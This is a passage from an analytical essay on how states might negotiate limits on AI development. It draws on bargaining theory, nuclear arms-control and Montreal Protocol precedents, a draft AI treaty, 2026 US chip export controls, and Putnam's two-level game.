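Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their data centres and societies against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Both proposals would reduce the temptation to strike first, but neither gives the leading country much reason to slow down, and Frelinger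 and Mueller say they do not aim to restrict the pace of progress. They also recommend the kind of protection that Hendrycks and Khoja warn against, because the two sides disagree about whether it is safer for a state's AI projects to be easy or hard to attack.

### How a threat changes the bargain

A threat that fails to stop a race may still persuade a state to negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon set out the bargaining model of war. War harms both sides, so there should always be some way to divide what they are fighting over that both would prefer to fighting. If a state expects to win a share p of the prize in a war but lose c through the fighting itself, it should accept any settlement worth at least p − c.

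The same reasoning applies to an AI race as to a war. Suppose 100 units of future benefit are at stake. The leader expects to win 75 by racing and the laggard 25, but each would lose 5 in the process, so racing, their outside option, is worth 70 to the leader and 20 to the laggard. Both would accept any treaty that gave the leader between 70 and 80 and the laggard the rest, but the leader would reject one that gave it only 60.

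Now suppose the laggard can sabotage the leader's project. Sabotage would leave the two sides level, with 50 each, but would also cost each of them 15 in damage and the risk of war, so each would end up with 35. The threat is credible because the laggard gets only 20 if it lets the race continue. (If sabotage cost the laggard more than 30, it would be bluffing.) The leader doesn't know how much its rival fears a war, and thinks there is an even chance that it would carry out the threat. The race is now worth

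0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 35 = 52.5

to the leader, and it will sign the treaty that gives it 60. It likes the terms no better than before, but its outside option has become worse.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on China preferring the risk of war to American domination, and on the United States preferring to give up some AI development rather than fight. The ABM Treaty followed the same pattern with less danger, as the Soviet Union became keener to limit missile defences once the United States had its own system to build.

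The threat can also backfire. If the leader can hide its project at a loss of 5, and hiding cuts the chance of sabotage to 10 per cent, a secret race is worth 61.5 to it, which is more than it would get from the treaty. The leader therefore hides its project, and the laggard knows less about its rival than it did before making the threat.

The laggard must also promise not to sabotage the leader if the leader signs. If the leader thinks there is still a 50% chance of sabotage after signing, the treaty is worth only 47.5 to it, and it will keep racing.

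The most dangerous failure starts with the laggard, which may doubt that the leader will honour a 60–40 split once the leader has a superintelligence and can take what it likes. Suppose the leader could then cut the laggard's share from 40 to 10. If the laggard thinks the chance of this is greater than one in six, it does better by attacking now and getting 35. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause wars in this way, because no earlier promise will bind the state that is about to become stronger. The leader can see the danger too, and AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so tries to attack first.

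Whether a government would attack a rival's AI project depends on what its leaders believe the AI could do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon expects countermeasures such as decoys, unpredictable movements and systems disconnected from networks to protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligence. He adds that no attacker could test a disarming strike in advance. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to attack an American project. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government might strike out of fear of a weapon that would never have worked.

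### What treaties and threats require

| | Treaty | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Each side must expect the other to comply, or expect to catch it if it cheats | Each side must believe the other would attack a project that crossed the line and leave the rest alone |
| **Visibility** | Inspectors, satellites or spies must be able to catch cheating | Spies must recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it |
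| **Consent at home** | Legislatures and companies must accept binding rules | Leaders can threaten without a vote, but the public must tolerate the risk of war |
| **Tolerance of error** | A false accusation starts a dispute, usually with time to settle it | A false alarm can start a war, and a missed warning can mean defeat |

Nobody has to ratify a threat, which may make threats look easier to arrange than an agreement. But the threatened government still has to restrain its own companies without seeming to surrender. Delaney suggests that American leaders could avoid that impression by saying they had slowed down for safety reasons of their own.

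The larger difference is that nuclear deterrence tolerates more error than deterrence by sabotage. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The Soviet Union could wait because many of its own missiles would have survived a real attack. A government that relies on sabotage can't safely wait, because it expects to lose its chance to act once its rival has a superintelligence.

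Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a way to bring about treaties rather than a permanent replacement for them. They expect each side's power to disrupt the other to push reluctant governments towards inspections and enforceable agreements, after which governments would rely less on threats. That pressure will last only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so a laggard that wants to trade its threat for a treaty would do better to negotiate before the leader moves its data centres out of reach.

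## How do other states bring a reluctant government in?

Other states usually start with money, trade or their own example rather than sabotage, which is the most violent way to make staying out of an agreement worse for a government. Suppose a government values the present situation at 10 and an agreement at 6, so it stays out. Other states could offer it a payment worth more than 4 to join, or threaten it with a penalty of more than 4 for staying out. They could also go ahead without it. If their new arrangement leaves outsiders with only 3, the government will join to get 6, though it would rather have kept the 10.

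These methods differ in what they require of the other states. If the reluctant government accepts a side payment, they have to pay it, and the next holdout will expect one too. A threatened penalty requires nothing more of them if the government gives in, but if it refuses, they must either cut off their own trade or admit they were bluffing. Going ahead without the government requires no payment or threat, provided the members gain from their arrangement even while it stays outside.

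### When the past is no longer available

Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the world* (2000) that some states join international institutions even though they lose by it, because more powerful states have taken away the situation they preferred. He called the ability to take it away "go-it-alone power". Many other political scientists explain international institutions by the gains every member makes.

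One of Gruber's cases is the European Monetary System of 1979, which tied European currencies to one another. France and Germany could have set it up by themselves. According to Gruber, Italy and Britain would have liked to keep the earlier floating exchange rates, but once their neighbours were going ahead, they preferred joining to staying out. He makes a similar argument about Mexico, which joined the North American Free Trade Agreement after the United States and Canada had signed their own trade deal.

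The theory is hard to test because it depends on what governments privately preferred, and a government that joins something unpopular has good reason to claim it had no choice. Britain also kept the pound out of the European Monetary System's exchange-rate mechanism until 1990, so it must have found staying out tolerable.

A trade bloc hurts outsiders by drawing business away from them, but a pause in AI development helps them, because they face less danger from the members' projects and get a chance to catch up. States that want to use go-it-alone power to spread a limit therefore have to attach a benefit that outsiders want and can get only by joining.

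### Reactors, guarantees and threats

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Members also agreed not to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states without inspections, which made it harder for countries that stayed out to import it. Countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on their alliances with the United States for protection from attack, which the treaty did not provide.

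The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, but most of them could not have built a bomb, so they gave up little by signing. West Germany is a better test, because it had the scientists and industry to build one and faced a large Soviet army across its border. Its leaders hated the treaty, and Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called it "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

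In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy found that West German leaders gave up the idea of acquiring nuclear weapons because the United States threatened to abandon them if they didn't. He disputes the usual explanation for why West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary. He found that German leaders persistently doubted the American guarantee and wanted nuclear weapons of their own. He argues that for such threats to work, the ally must depend on its protector and believe that the protection will continue if it complies.

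An example with invented numbers shows why the second condition matters. Suppose West Germany valued American protection at 50 and its own bomb at 20. If building the bomb would certainly end the protection, building would leave it 30 worse off, so it should hold back. But if it thought the Americans were 70 per cent likely to leave anyway, holding back would save only 30 per cent of 50, or 15. That is less than the 20 it would gain from the bomb, so it should build.

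West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. American pressure is probably only part of the explanation, because Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, had become chancellor a few weeks before the signing. South Korea also fits Gerzhoy's argument. It too relied on American troops, and in 1976, after American pressure, it dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

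Pressure failed where the target depended less on the United States, or where the United States wanted something else more. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Nixon stopped pressing Israel to sign in 1969. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India, which had tested bombs and still had not signed. A government deciding whether to hold out could reasonably conclude that the penalty might not last.

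North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors, but the reactors never arrived. North Korea later announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear programme.

A side payment can also help a state do what the treaty forbids. India got the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips given as a reward for signing an AI agreement would pose the same problem, since a state needs them both for permitted uses and for a breakout.

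### Why nobody stayed out of the Montreal Protocol

The states that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 worried that if they cut their own production of CFCs, factories could move to countries that had not joined, and the ozone layer would be no better off. They therefore agreed to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also banned imports of non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing the chemicals. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the same limits were exempt.

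The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a ban on trade with outsiders gives the agreement a tipping point, because the ban does more harm to outsiders as more countries join. Suppose joining costs a country 6, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If members account for 30 per cent of that trade, staying out costs the country 3, so it stays out. If they account for 70 per cent, staying out costs 7, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. The tipping point is 60 per cent, where the two costs are equal, and below it each country waits for others to join.

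The negotiators solved this problem by delaying the protocol's start until at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to join early and bear the cost alone. The threat of a trade ban was also believable, because members wanted the ban to keep their own factories from moving abroad. Barrett points out that members don't have to carry out a threat like this if it works.

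Developing countries needed money as well. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods to member states, also joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

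Downs and colleagues object that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That objection applies to the rich countries that made most of the CFCs in 1987, but it is weaker for China and India, which were increasing their use and had no plans to cut it.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that most limits lack. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a bearable cost, and the largest of them, DuPont, had come to support international controls. Customs officers could recognise goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical. Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had no effective penalty for staying out and which the United States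 never ratified.

Customs officers can stop AI chips at a border, as they can refrigerators. The products of AI are more like the circuit boards, because a government could hardly ban every drug, film or piece of software made with an unmonitored model.

### What the draft agreement would do to outsiders

A draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies all this to AI. Only members could own or make AI chips in any quantity. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need permission to sell them ordinary advanced chips, a category that includes those in a modern phone. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build its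 own supply chain and then leave.

Scher and colleagues call the freedom to own chips without fear of attack "a positive incentive to join", but a country that can buy chips freely today may not see it as one. In Gruber's terms, the founders would be taking away the status quo and offering part of it back.

Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, although Scher and colleagues would let members withdraw access to both that computing power and AI models. If an outsider started a prohibited project, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes. This resembles the threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the draft would require an attacker to state publicly its purpose and what would make it stop, and the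 agreement's council would review the attack.

Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. Outsiders would not have promised this, so striking a nuclear-armed outsider would be as dangerous with the agreement as without it. The penalty would be most believable against weak states, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, spend that time handing over or destroying its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and remain open to attack afterwards. These terms would discourage members from leaving, but they should also make a cautious government think harder before joining, because leaving could never restore its original position.

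Other states that joined would have little say over the rules. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, and together they could amend the agreement for everyone. They would also pay for it, which is a small side payment to the other members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same ban on chips for outsiders but shares power more widely, through a 15-member council with ten elected members and a conference in which every state has one vote. Brazil or Indonesia would probably find that version easier to accept, but the United States and China could be outvoted under it.

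### Who pushes the first two?

The scheme depends on the United States and China joining first. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two to attract nearly every other country, which seems plausible given how much of the world's trade and technology they control. But the coalition can't pressure the United States and China to join by threatening to cut them off, because it doesn't exist until they have joined.

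Neither the United States nor China can easily pause alone, since a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in about six months. Scher and colleagues think that if both countries paused, others would take longer to catch up, perhaps a couple of years. So the two together have some go-it-alone power over the rest of the world, but neither has much over the other.

Other states could try to supply the missing pressure. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make things that American AI developers can't do without. But all three countries rely to some degree on American protection, so the threat Gerzhoy describes, that an ally will withdraw its protection, would work against them. If the Dutch government stopped exports to force the United States into an AI treaty, it would be confronting the ally it depends on for defence.

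Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect that to change once leaders understand the danger, and until then they suggest starting with less demanding steps such as sharing information. Without that change, each government would have to win the other over by offering something it wants. The most obvious thing the United States can offer China is chips.

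### Chips as a bargaining counter

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on selling chips to China during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped refusing licences for certain advanced chips by default and began judging each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not use up factory capacity that American customers need.

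On 16 November BIS released a much stricter rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, or owned from there, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under American arms embargoes.
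- Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exporters need a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the seller files monthly reports.
- BIS formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and was never enforced.

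The United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for certain approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 chips could reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. Even if BIS enforced its rule perfectly, Chinese companies could therefore still do training that the agreement would forbid.

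Supporters of the controls see them as leverage. Chinese developers can't get enough chips at home, so the United States could relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint. The timing of the November rule fits this view. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats before meeting Chinese leaders, and the rule came out as he set off to see Xi in Shenzhen. But the article also gives a simpler motive, that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

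By Gerzhoy's logic, a penalty changes a government's behaviour only if the government can end it by complying. The press release from BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions, and mentions nothing that China could do to have them lifted. As long as China has no way to get the controls lifted, they slow it down without giving it a reason to sign an agreement. An American president could offer to lift them in exchange for one, though Congress might object. China's interest in export controls at the 2024 talks in Switzerland suggests that it would at least listen to such an offer.

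Critics argue that the controls drive China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Scher and colleagues, who want much tighter controls, also acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain makes some notable AI chips. The controls can't be the only cause, because China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the United States first imposed broad restrictions on AI chips. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, and given Chinese AI companies more reason to buy domestic chips.

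Both views can be right, because chip controls may give the United States real leverage that shrinks over time. Suppose that China values access to American chips at 40 today and values avoiding an AI limit at 25, and that the United States offers access in exchange for accepting the limit. If Chinese chipmakers close a tenth of the remaining gap each year, and the value of access falls in proportion, the offer is worth taking for four years. If tighter controls lead them to close a fifth of it each year, the offer is worth taking for only two. Tighter controls might also make access more valuable at first, but even at a starting value of 60, the offer would be worth taking for only three years. The United States would then do better to make the trade early, or to keep the controls loose enough that China has less reason to replace American chips.

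A promise of chips also has to be believable. BIS loosened its policy in January and tightened it in November, so Chinese officials might expect another reversal after the next election or scandal. They could sign, take the chips, and keep building their own industry in case the supply stopped. The United States would then have China's signature but no leverage over whether it complied.

### What the other states have to trade

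Most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain, so a cap on training would do them little direct harm. Some of them still matter a great deal, because AI chips pass through their factories, ports and data centres.

Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain with very few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them, and two or three companies, most of them South Korean, dominate memory production. If one of these countries stayed out of an agreement and kept selling to everyone, the ban on supplying outsiders would fail. Each could therefore demand a lot in return for joining, either security guarantees or compensation for lost sales.

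Taiwan is a special problem because China would object to its joining an AI agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a member of that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

Countries such as Malaysia, which have land, electricity and data centres, can refuse to host prohibited projects or earn money by hosting them. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November rule, the US Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. It also reports that, the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That announcement could not have been a response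 to the published version, though Malaysia may well have expected the rule.

This kind of pressure can also harm friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. That gives their government a reason to look for other suppliers, and if China can sell it good enough chips, the threat of exclusion becomes much weaker. Barrett's tipping point then works in reverse, since each country that buys elsewhere makes it easier for the next one to stay out.

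Third countries can also do things that the United States and China can't do for themselves, such as offering asylum to whistleblowers from either side. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The infrastructure would serve as collateral, and the host would need enough protection to refuse if a superpower asked for its chips back.

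## How does domestic politics set what a negotiator can accept?

An offer of chips or money may persuade a president and still fail, because other people at home can block the deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), called this a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time, and a concession that makes sense in the foreign negotiation may lose the leader the support of an industry or party at home.

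A government's win-set is the set of agreements it could get accepted at home, and two governments can make a deal only if it lies in both win-sets. Putnam counts any necessary consent as ratification, whether or not anyone votes. For example, if trade unions can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate, the government needs their consent too.

Domestic groups can only accept or reject the text the negotiators agreed on, because any change reopens the talks. Each group compares the deal with what it expects without one, so groups that would lose little without an agreement are the hardest to satisfy. For this reason, Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

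### Where two win-sets overlap

Suppose a scale ranks limits on AI by strictness, from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a worldwide halt). State A prefers weak limits and state B prefers strict ones. The table shows which deals are possible in three situations.

| Situation in state A | A can accept | B can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0–40 | 30–70 | 30–40 |
| The legislature rejects anything above 25 | 0–25 | 30–70 | None |
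| The public demands stronger limits | 20–60 | 30–70 | 30–60 |

In the second row, the talks fail even if both leaders want a deal. In the third, public pressure makes much stricter deals possible and also stops A's leader from settling for a symbolic agreement below 20. A legislature can also push a government toward an agreement. In 1921, Congress's reluctance to pay for battleships gave the United States a reason to sign the Washington Naval Treaty.

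An overlap doesn't guarantee a deal, because leaders can still refuse. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the Senate and the American public would have accepted the Versailles Treaty of 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted too. President Wilson rejected the reservations, and the treaty failed in the Senate.

Leaders can also enlarge a win-set by bringing in other issues. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to stop holding down its oil prices. Putnam found that a faction within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted alone. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, posed as reluctant while privately favouring the stimulus. Putnam admits it is hard to prove what the three governments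 would have done without the summit. He also thinks foreign pressure is more likely to backfire when it comes from an adversary, so what worked among allies in Bonn might not work between the United States and China.

A side payment helps secure a deal by winning over people who could otherwise block it, and its total value to the country matters much less. When President Carter needed votes for the Panama Canal Treaty, he offered public works projects to wavering senators. By the same reasoning, a supply of American chips would do little to bring China into an AI agreement if it benefited only officials who already supported one.

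### Why a leader might want tied hands

A small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. If A and B in the example split the difference, they agree on a strictness of 35. If A's legislature will accept nothing above 32, B has to settle for 32 or less, which is closer to what A wants. American negotiators used this tactic over the Panama Canal, warning the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

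The tactic works only if the other side believes it. Suppose A's leader claims that the legislature's limit is 32, but B suspects that it is 40. B gains nothing without a deal and gains 1 for every point of strictness above 30. It can offer 32 and be sure of gaining 2, or insist on 40 and gain 10 if A is bluffing. B should insist on 40 unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that the claim is true. If B thinks the odds are even, it will insist and accept a 50 per cent chance that the talks collapse.

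Domestic constraints on a negotiator also make the country a less reliable partner. Putnam distinguishes cheating from what he calls involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it through the legislature. Inspectors can't prevent this. If the other side fears involuntary defection, it will ask for more in return for signing, and may prefer to wait until the domestic fight is over.

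### Leaders who don't face a free vote

An authoritarian leader also needs consent, though from fewer people. In Putnam's example, Japan's constitution, as officials interpreted it in 1930, gave the armed forces a special role in approving a naval treaty. In other countries, a leader might need the consent of party factions, ministries or the managers of state companies.

Putnam expected a secure dictator to have a larger win-set than an elected leader and so to reach agreement more easily. But the dictator also has a weaker bargaining position, because foreigners are unlikely to believe that public opinion rules out a concession. If state A were a dictatorship, B would probably not believe that 32 was A's limit, even if A's army really would reject anything stricter.

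Foreign governments may not know what the army would reject. Even at Bonn, where every participant was a democracy, the negotiators usually misjudged one another's domestic politics. Any outside estimate of what China's leaders could get accepted at home is therefore quite doubtful.

If researchers infer a government's win-set (the deals it could get approved at home) from the deals it accepts, the theory will seem to fit every case. American arms treaties provide a better test, because senators vote in public and historians can find out what presidents promised them.

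### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in milk and children's teeth. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had his own ideas and was not drawn to a test ban. Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protests in the United States and abroad led his administration to make a test ban a priority in arms talks.

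The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A complete ban would have required inspections to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet government had offered no more than three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, which some members of Congress already considered too few. Underground tests release much less fallout, so a partial ban addressed most of the public's fears and restricted the armed forces much less than a complete ban would have.

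President Kennedy still had to win over the hawks, who put military strength ahead of agreements with rivals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere;
- better detection of foreign tests.

Kennedy agreed to them. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, describe Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, as a crucial endorser. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with support from 83 per cent of the Democrats who voted and 76 per cent of the Republicans. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground.

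Fear of fallout helps explain why the two sides discussed a test ban, but not why they agreed on one in 1963, since the fear was already strong in the 1950s. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shaken both leaders, and by then both countries had learned a great deal from testing in the atmosphere. We also can't tell from the vote how many senators the safeguards won over, because nobody knows how the senators would have voted without them.

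### Did the freeze movement bring Reagan to the table?

President Reagan took office in 1981 planning to rebuild the American nuclear arsenal before negotiating. The new head of his arms control agency called the country's experience with the SALT treaties "painful and unsatisfactory", according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied for it in New York in June 1982, and later that year voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent of Americans supported it. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes President Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, as saying that the White House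 feared losing both congressional support for new weapons and votes in the 1984 election. McFarlane organised a campaign against the freeze, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze movement.

The nuclear freeze movement did not get what it asked for. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one, Reagan won re-election easily, and his administration never negotiated a freeze.

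Jeffrey Knopf, who had taken part in the movement as a student, asked instead whether protest made the government more willing to negotiate. He compared the freeze campaign with earlier protests against nuclear tests and missile defences, and ran a statistical analysis of American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) reports that protest was a significant source of those decisions. In his account, the freeze movement got Reagan to talk to the Soviet Union earlier than he had intended and made officials hurry to prepare proposals. But Knopf also found that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began.

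The timing of the talks partly fits this account. Negotiations on long-range missiles opened in June 1982, when the movement was near its height. But negotiations on medium-range missiles in Europe had opened in November 1981, before the movement's largest rally and most of its referendums. The European allies better explain these earlier talks. NATO had agreed in 1979 both to accept new American missiles and to seek talks about them, and huge crowds were now protesting in European cities.

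In one case, protesters may have supplied the American position. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, an offer known as the zero option. History News Network recounts that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told an activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. The administration adopted it partly to weaken the protesters, and the Soviet Union refused. Six years later, the INF Treaty eliminated the missiles on both sides. This may be an exception to Knopf's finding about details, though he also credits European protests with helping to bring about the treaty.

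Other explanations give protest a smaller role. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in late 1983, and the two sides reached an agreement only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By then the American movement was losing momentum. Some observers give Reagan sole credit for the change in relations and think the activists had negligible influence. But in *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that Western activists influenced Soviet policy. Wittner adds that Gorbachev often met leaders of the peace movement and acknowledged a debt to their ideas. If they are right, the movement may have changed the Soviet win-set more than the American one.

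Reagan's own views may also have mattered. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He may have been trying to calm voters or expressing an existing dislike of nuclear weapons. Knopf thinks the freeze movement may have helped bring out that dislike.

These causes are hard to separate, because fear of war can lead people to protest and also make governments want to talk. A statistical analysis can account for this only as far as researchers can measure the danger. Knopf claims only that protest made talks start sooner, which fits the evidence. Wittner, who sympathises with the movement, goes further and says it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. But the Soviet Union was collapsing by then, which would have changed nuclear policy anyway.

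### A popular treaty that the Senate rejected

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban to underground tests. President Clinton signed it, the Joint Chiefs supported it, and large majorities of Americans favoured it in polls. Clinton had also promised to spend billions of dollars a year to keep the country's weapons reliable without testing them. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, 19 short of the two-thirds it needed. Every Democrat who voted supported it, but only 7 per cent of the Republicans did.

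Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. Many also had a partisan reason to deny Clinton a success, only months after his impeachment trial. It isn't possible to tell from the vote alone which reason mattered more. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a senator who distrusts arms control behaves the same way as one who wants the president to fail.

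The public seems to have mattered less than in 1963. Moving tests underground had largely ended the fear of fallout, and few senators expected to lose an election over the treaty. Arms control has also attracted little attention since then. Shortly before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, 83 per cent of Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about it. Public support is unlikely to enlarge a win-set much unless senators think voters will punish them for ignoring it.

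The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not start again in the two decades after the rejection. But the treaty can't come into force until the United States and several other countries ratify it.

### Why hawks get treaties more cheaply

Republican presidents have won larger Senate majorities for their arms treaties than Democratic presidents have. Kreps and colleagues explain this by arguing that a hawkish president's signature is stronger evidence that a treaty is safe than a dovish president's. Most senators know less than the president about whether a rival will keep its word. A hawk would normally refuse to cut weapons unless the treaty was safe, while a dove, who puts less weight on military strength, might want to cut them anyway.

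Suppose senators think there is a 60 per cent chance that a treaty is safe, and want to be 80 per cent sure before they vote for it. A hawkish president would sign any safe treaty but only one in ten unsafe ones. If this president signs, the chance that the treaty is safe rises to

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94 per cent,

and the senators approve it. A very dovish president would sign either kind, so the chance stays at 60 per cent and they reject it.

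The dovish president can solve this problem by winning the support of a hawkish senator who understands the issue. That senator will usually want something in return, such as more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium. They argue that the hawk's endorsement is still informative when the president has bargained for it, because the hawk would demand more to support an unsafe treaty. If other senators see the hawk accept a modest concession, they can infer that the treaty is safe.

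The idea was tested on two pairs of treaties. Each pair has one treaty from a Republican president and one from a Democratic president, and both cover similar weapons in the same era.

| Agreement | President | What the president promised | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | A rise of about 4 per cent in defence spending | No vote |
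| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Bush, Republican | Very little | No votes against |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

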